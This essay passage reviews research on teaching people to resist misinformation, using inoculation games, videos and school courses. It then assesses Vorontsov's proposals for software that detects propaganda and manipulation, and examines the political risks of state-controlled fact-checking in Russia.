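Researchers separate the two with signal detection theory, which was developed for problems such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen. They calculate

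d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of false items the person rejects, F is the share of true items the person rejects, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. The pupil's d′ is 1.09 before the lesson, still 1.09 after lesson A and 1.68 after lesson B. A second measure, c, records how ready the person is to reject things in general, and only that measure changes after lesson A.

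The difference matters more outside the classroom, where most news is probably true. If five items in a hundred are false, lesson A leads the pupil to reject one more falsehood and 19 more truths. People also lean towards doubt already. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a 2025 meta-analysis of experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries, found that participants were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. Teaching pupils only to be more suspicious would therefore address the smaller problem.

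*Bad News* did poorly when researchers began to measure general suspicion separately from discernment. *Re-examining the bad news game* lists the earlier results. In the largest test, which had more than 14,000 online players but no control group, discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations and suspicion by 0.40. In a controlled test with 198 people, suspicion rose by 0.47 among those who played, while their discernment rose by a statistically insignificant 0.09. The paper's own experiment, with true and false headlines from India, found no improvement in discernment.

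The strongest reply is *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes this as a direct rebuttal of the first re-analysis, which covered only eight studies. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* reached the same conclusion in October 2026 about a briefing on the misinformation "playbook".

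 The *Misinformation playbook* result matters because it comes from outside the games and videos that started the argument.

Vorontsov's third question, about the source's interests, applies here. Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, who worked on the 33-study analysis, also helped make the YouTube videos, and Boston Review calls van der Linden the most influential modern proponent of inoculation theory. Still, theirs is by far the larger body of evidence. Inoculation probably improves discernment on average, though the Indian result shows that a particular game may fail with a particular set of headlines.

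An earlier meta-analysis, published by Lu, Hu and colleagues in 2023, also favoured inoculation but deserves less weight. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) published a correction to make clear that it included studies without random assignment. About two weeks later, Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious concerns about it in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

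### From spotting tricks to finding the truth

Even a pupil who recognises every technique may not know what is true, because accurate news can be emotional and lies can be written calmly. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of this problem with 7,286 people. A video about emotional manipulation helped participants identify it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. When the researchers also prompted people to think about accuracy, they became better at telling them apart, because they believed more of the true headlines.

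People also have to use the skill unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that most evidence comes from tests that ask directly about a technique. They examined what people do in a feed, where they have to notice the technique themselves, and found that inoculation had limited effects. This supports Vorontsov's emphasis on habits, though forming a habit takes longer than watching a video.

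Two experiments in the Indian state of Bihar suggest that such teaching may need to last months. Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, gave people about an hour of training and found no significant improvement on average in their ability to identify misinformation. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, worked with a state government agency to test a four-month school course on health misinformation in a randomised trial with 13,500 students in 583 villages. Students who were offered the course became significantly better at telling true information from false. Four months later, the improvement had lasted and extended to political claims, which the course had not covered. Their parents had also become more discerning.

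This trial is the best evidence for what Vorontsov proposes, since it tested repeated lessons at school rather than a single video or game. It also provides some details he leaves out, including a course length, a curriculum and a measure of success. However, the lessons were about health, and the state agency had no obvious reason to want pupils to believe the false claims, whereas the Russian state would have a reason to want pupils to believe its war propaganda.

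### How quickly does it wear off?

*Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites an experiment on climate change in which inoculation still gave full protection after a week. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments that followed 11,759 participants for longer. Texts and videos could remain effective for a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Reminders that helped people remember the lesson made the fading effects stronger again.

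So people seem to lose the protection largely because they forget what they learned. That favours a school subject over a one-off campaign, because a school can repeat the same techniques every year. An exam on the last day of term would also overstate how much pupils retain. A better test would come months later and use unfamiliar headlines, half of them true.

### Lessons for the age of chatbots

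AI can help write the lessons. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) used a language model to help produce prebunking messages about false election rumours and tested them on 4,293 registered American voters. Belief in the rumours fell among supporters of both parties, and the effect lasted at least a week. Such help could make it cheaper to keep a course up to date, but the study did not test how well people resist persuasion by AI.

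People may need different lessons to build that resistance. Inoculation videos typically warn against emotional language, scapegoating and personal attacks, but the most persuasive chatbots overwhelm people with apparent facts. A pupil who has learned to distrust angry posts might find a polite list of 25 claims reassuring. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need direct experience of AI's failures, because being told about them is not enough. The paper proposes this as a theory of teaching and does not test it.

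Vorontsov's case studies would suit the approach. A class could ask a chatbot to argue that the moon landing was faked, divide its claims among the pupils and look up each one. They would then do the same with an argument that the landing was real, so that the exercise rewarded pupils for telling true claims from false ones and not for rejecting everything the chatbot produced.

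## Can software point out manipulation, and who decides what counts?

People forget what they are taught, and nobody has time to check every claim, so Vorontsov expects software to do part of the work. He told Scientific Russia that spam had led to spam filters and viruses to antivirus programs, and that "anti-fake, anti-post-truth, and anti-propaganda software" would inevitably follow. The comparison is optimistic, because nearly everyone who receives spam agrees that it is spam, while about half of Russians might object to a warning on the moon-hoax theory.

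### Three levels of protection

Vorontsov wants protection at the level of the state, organisations and individual readers. The state would monitor information on a large scale. Its communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, already finds and blocks websites that promote terrorism, extremism or drugs. Fact-checking groups, usually journalists and volunteers, would get better search systems. One early example on his 2021 slides is ClaimBuster, a 2015 program that sorts sentences into non-factual, unimportant and worth checking, so people need to examine only the last group.

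He predicted that individual readers would have browser extensions that mark fakes and manipulative passages, show alternative opinions and link to evidence or refutations. *Media manipulation detection* (Barkhatova, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind for English text, developed at Immanuel Kant Baltic Federal University in Russia. It highlights words from fixed lists, including 180 emotional words, 26 absolutes such as "always", and 100 loaded descriptions such as "fanatic" or "hero". It also looks for vague sourcing, such as "experts say".

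Word lists are fast and easy to inspect, but they ignore context. The prototype can flag "pain" in a sentence about the "pain points" of a supply chain. Its fact-checker compares sentences with the verdicts of three American organisations, and Barkhatova calls it superficial because it makes mistakes in both directions. She tried the extension on chatbot-written texts designed to contain the features and on 12 real web pages, but gives no error rates. The sites she names, The Federalist, Daily Caller and Breitbart, are all on the American right, so results from them can't show whether the extension treats left-wing rhetoric the same way.

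Vorontsov's own laboratory at Moscow State University was meant to study polarisation and the emotional impact of texts, as well as fakes and manipulative speech. It existed by December 2022, when Vorontsov, speaking as its head, set out a method for labelling manipulation. In a February 2024 talk, Vorontsov, still its head, presented a "knowledge workshop" for finding and summarising scientific papers, with a prototype called SciSearch.ai. Neither talk presented an anti-propaganda tool that a reader could install.

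### Twelve tasks, four types

In his 2021 talk to the Academy's Presidium, Vorontsov started from a scientific review that divided fake-news detection into seven tasks. He thought this too narrow, since propaganda also works through half-truths, omissions and manipulative wording. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues made a similar point about the war in Ukraine in *Challenges and Opportunities in Information Manipulation Detection*, a paper for which they collected more than 38 million posts from Russian media outlets.

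His longer list has twelve tasks. Software should detect manipulative techniques, omissions, deception (including rumours and hoaxes), clickbait, disagreements between texts, elements of an ideology or myth, and direct aggression such as threats or recruitment. It should also check facts, rate sources, estimate readers' emotional reactions, identify the target audience and predict how fast a message will spread. He reduces most of these to four types of problem.

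| What the program does | What it works on | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies a text | One message or sentence | Is this review a lie? |
| Compares two texts | A claim and an article, or a headline and its article | Does the article support the headline? |
| Marks fragments | Passages within one text | Which words belittle the opponent? |
| Clusters opinions | Many texts about one event | How many rival accounts are there? |

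To find an omission, the program has to compare the text with another report of the same event, because nothing in the text itself shows that a fact is missing. Stance detection also compares texts, and sorts them into those that agree with a claim, disagree with it, only discuss it or are unrelated to it. If the claim is that Americans landed on the moon, a news story about the VCIOM poll would only discuss it.

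A program can use linguistic markers to detect deception. Vorontsov lists padding and repetition, a categorical tone, strong and mostly negative emotion, impersonal verbs, and a lack of detail about time and place. A sentence such as "It has long been known that certain forces are behind this" has several of these markers, but so does much honest official prose. His list also includes both overcomplicated sentences and oversimplification, so a program can't just add up the markers. It has to learn from examples which combinations matter, using court records or texts by people whom researchers asked to lie, for instance.

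### Two reports with the same words

Vorontsov's best illustration compares two news reports about the same event. Both mention "Poroshenko" (Petro Poroshenko, then president of Ukraine), "Russia" and "Ukraine" equally often. In the first report, Poroshenko is the grammatical subject, Russia is the one acting, and the negative words attach to "Russia" and "the Kremlin". In the second, Poroshenko is the object, Russia is only a place, and the negative words attach to "Kiev" and "Ukraine".

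Suppose each name appears four times in each report. A program that only counts names gets (4, 4, 4) for both and can't distinguish them. If it counts "Russia as actor" and "Russia as place" separately, the first report might score (4, 0) and the second (0, 4). These scores are as far apart as they can be on that measure, and they give some indication of whom each report blames.

Vorontsov developed this idea with D. G. Feldman and T. R. Sadekova in *Combining Facts, Semantic Roles and Sentiment Lexicon in A Generative Model for Opinion Mining*, a paper for the 2020 Dialogue conference, according to the catalogue RusNLP. They treat an opinion as a stable combination of who did what to whom, the names a text uses, the role each participant plays, and the positive or negative tone around them. The topic model takes each of these as a separate kind of data alongside the ordinary words, and clusters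 reports that share a combination.

The method works without anyone deciding which report is right. It could show a reader one report from each of two accounts of an event, which makes it the part of his programme that depends least on anyone's politics. But it can't show the reader which account to believe, and a false account that many outlets repeat would form a cluster just as a true one would.

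### How well do the programs work?

In 2021, Vorontsov called these tasks "entirely solvable" with current methods, though his own figures were more mixed. Deception detectors scored between 70% and 92% depending on the task, but had trouble with texts from a different dataset. Stance detection reached an F1 score of 97% on news, while the best accuracy on Twitter was 68%.

F1 combines two quantities:

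F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the program's flags that are correct and R is the share of the real cases that it flags. It is useful because a program can easily do well on one by neglecting the other.

Recent results for Russian show how misleading even F1 can be. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025), in *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*, ran a competition in which programs had to decide whether a paragraph contained any of 25 persuasion techniques. The best F1 for Russian was 0.87, but a program that flagged every paragraph would have scored 0.86 (P = 0.75, R = 1), because human annotators had found a technique in 444 of the 590 test paragraphs. The Bulgarian result is more encouraging, since the best program scored 0.88 and flagging everything would have scored about 0.70.

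Naming the technique was much harder. The best average F1 across the techniques was 0.21 for Russian and 0.32 for Bulgarian and Polish. This average gives rare techniques the same weight as common ones, so a tool could score higher than this on loaded language and still be nearly useless at spotting a straw man.

*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators also had difficulty, most of all with techniques such as whataboutism, straw men and false equivalence, which require a reader to remember what the argument was originally about. Newer language models may well beat the 2025 scores, but they will still need examples that people have labelled reliably. *ZenPropaganda* (Chernyavskiy, Shomova and colleagues, 2024) provides some in Russian, taken from texts about the coronavirus in which experts labelled the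 manipulative passages.

Readers would also soon learn to ignore an extension that highlighted every sentence containing a persuasion technique, even if it made no mistakes. In the 2026 corpus, 59% of the sentences from Russian social media contained at least one technique, so more than half the page would be highlighted.

*SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found that judging outlets instead of sentences, though simpler, misses too much. Trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and recorded whether each supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the results that did, because mainstream sites carried such narratives too. This is a problem for any state that relies on blocking websites and for any extension that rates only the source. Reading the content solves it, provided that people can agree on what counts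 as a propaganda narrative.

### Whose labels?

In a December 2022 talk to a committee on Russian AI standards, Vorontsov described how experts label manipulation. For each case, an expert marks the manipulative fragment, its target and one of 18 types. Eight of the types make something look bad, three make something look good, three obscure the source and four involve faulty reasoning.

His examples of manipulation include more than criticism of Russia. He uses the label "devaluation" for a former Ukrainian deputy's remark that Zelensky merely plays the role of president, and "name-calling" for a report that the Taliban had called NATO's policy in Afghanistan a failure. He classes the mayor of Vladivostok's promise to improve public transport as sloganeering.

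A manipulation label describes a statement's wording, not its truth. One of Vorontsov's examples of negative exaggeration is a scientist's warning that Russia was on the threshold of the most powerful wave of the pandemic so far. Vorontsov doesn't date the warning, but the Omicron wave of early 2022 brought Russia by far its highest daily case counts. If the scientist spoke shortly before that wave, the warning was right, and a reader who saw the label might have ignored it.

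Since experts disagree about such cases, Vorontsov proposes to score a program against the level of agreement among them:

relative accuracy = (average agreement of program with experts) / (average agreement of experts with each other) × 100%.

The agreement score runs from 0 to 1 and combines four measures: whether two people marked the same cases, named the same targets, chose the same types and selected the same words. If experts agree with each other at 0.50 and the program agrees with them at 0.45, the program's relative accuracy is 90%. Vorontsov says that at 100% or more, the program works no worse than the experts.

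This is a sensible way to score a task without a single right answer, but a program can reach 100% by copying its experts' politics. If they all consider "special military operation" neutral and "invasion" manipulatively harsh, a program that labels the terms the same way would get full marks. Yet Vorontsov's list of types also includes euphemism, and experts in Kyiv would apply that label to "special military operation".

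Vorontsov, who sees post-truth as a weapon in hybrid wars, has strong views about which ideas are harmful. In 2021 his twelve tasks covered "potentially dangerous" discourse. By December 2022 he was calling it "destructive" discourse and had added values to what software should detect. He told Scientific Russia that ideas can be constructive or destructive, and that developers must put "a positive value system" into their technology.

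China's invented verdict on Mao, which Vorontsov praises as positive propaganda, would be a good test of such software. Flattering exaggeration is one of his 18 types of manipulation, so a consistent program would have to flag the verdict. If the developers exempted it because its effect was constructive, the program would detect only the propaganda they disliked.

### "You are being manipulated"

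Calling something manipulation can itself be manipulative. Pereverzeva (2026), in *Автоматический анализ метаманипуляции в новостных текстах* ("Automatic analysis of metamanipulation in the news"), uses "metamanipulation" to mean telling an audience that somebody else is manipulating them or people they care about. She argues that such a warning can make people less alert, because they passively accept the idea from someone who also has interests, rather than noticing any manipulation themselves. The fear or anger that follows makes critical thought harder.

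She studied the Telegram channels of 17 Russian-language media outlets, 12 with federal status and five that Russia has blocked. A program picked out 88 statements that seemed to involve manipulating people or instilling ideas in them, but only 26 were relevant. The other 62, about 70%, included cases where a verb had a different sense, such as instilling hope or aiming missiles.

The 26 statements came from 11 channels, and no camp stood out as using the technique more than the others. When a channel named a manipulator, it was usually the other side. A federal channel wrote that the Ukrainian armed forces were manipulating trusting pensioners, teenagers and migrants into carrying out terrorist attacks. Radio Liberty, which Russia has blocked, wrote that Russian propaganda was persuading children and adults that life in North Korea was good. In one case the manipulators were on the channel's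 own side. RT reported an American complaint that its journalists were undermining support for Ukraine, and its editor-in-chief took the complaint as a compliment.

Twenty-six statements are too few to measure how common the practice is. Some accusations of manipulation are also true, such as the warnings about telephone fraudsters in several of her examples. She considers calm warnings less manipulative than emotional ones, but that distinction concerns style, and an accurate warning can be emotional.

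Her argument applies to Vorontsov's browser extension. A "manipulative" label on a paragraph is an accusation from a third party, and a reader who accepts it without checking is as passive as before. Whoever controls the extension could use it in the same way as the channels she studied.

### The state as fact-checker

The Russian state already decides what is false and enforces its decisions with prison sentences. Vorontsov was not quite right when he told Scientific Russia that legislation did not cover fakes. Since March 2019, prosecutors have been able to get Roskomnadzor to block "unreliable" information of public importance. In March 2022, Russia made it a crime to spread knowingly false information about its armed forces, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for what he said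 on YouTube about the killings in Bucha.

State-backed projects also use the language of fact-checking. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, describes "War on Fakes", which endorses claims that fit the official narrative and dismisses others as manipulation. Another project, Lapsha.Media, invites users to submit analyses of supposed fakes. Russia also sponsors an international Global Fact-Checking Network, and the head of the state news agency TASS has said it uses AI to identify false information. Asmolov treats this remark as a statement of intent, not as evidence that the system works.

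These projects complicate Vorontsov's plan to give fact-checkers better tools. A search system that finds the origin of a claim in seconds would help "War on Fakes" as much as it would help an independent journalist. Asmolov adds that AI concentrates the power to define what is credible in systems that few people can inspect but many treat as neutral.

Vorontsov told Scientific Russia that "we cannot ban everything" and that he wants a balance between security and freedom of speech that rests on public consensus. He considers it impossible and even inappropriate to stop people from reading manipulative texts, and would give them hints and links instead. Readers can ignore a mistaken hint, whereas the laws on false information let the state block a page so that they can't read it at all.

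The weak point is the consensus, which Vorontsov describes as an "explicit or implicit agreement between authorities and civil society". In a country where people can go to prison for contradicting the army, silence out of fear looks the same as implicit agreement. Even a monitoring system that produced only hints would give the authorities a list of pages to block.

Better-designed hints could reduce the danger. Asmolov suggests using AI to show competing interpretations and the assumptions behind them instead of issuing verdicts, while insisting that this doesn't make all claims equally valid. Vorontsov's clusters of opinions and links to evidence would suit this approach better than a warning that a text contains "elements of a certain ideology".

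His scoring formula could also help expose political bias. Researchers could recruit labellers from opposing camps and compare agreement within each camp with agreement between them. They could also swap the names in a sentence, replacing Zelensky with Putin, and see whether the labels changed. Both camps would probably agree when a report relies on an unnamed witness, so an extension could mark that with some confidence. Where the camps disagreed, the extension could show the reader both labels and who had chosen each.
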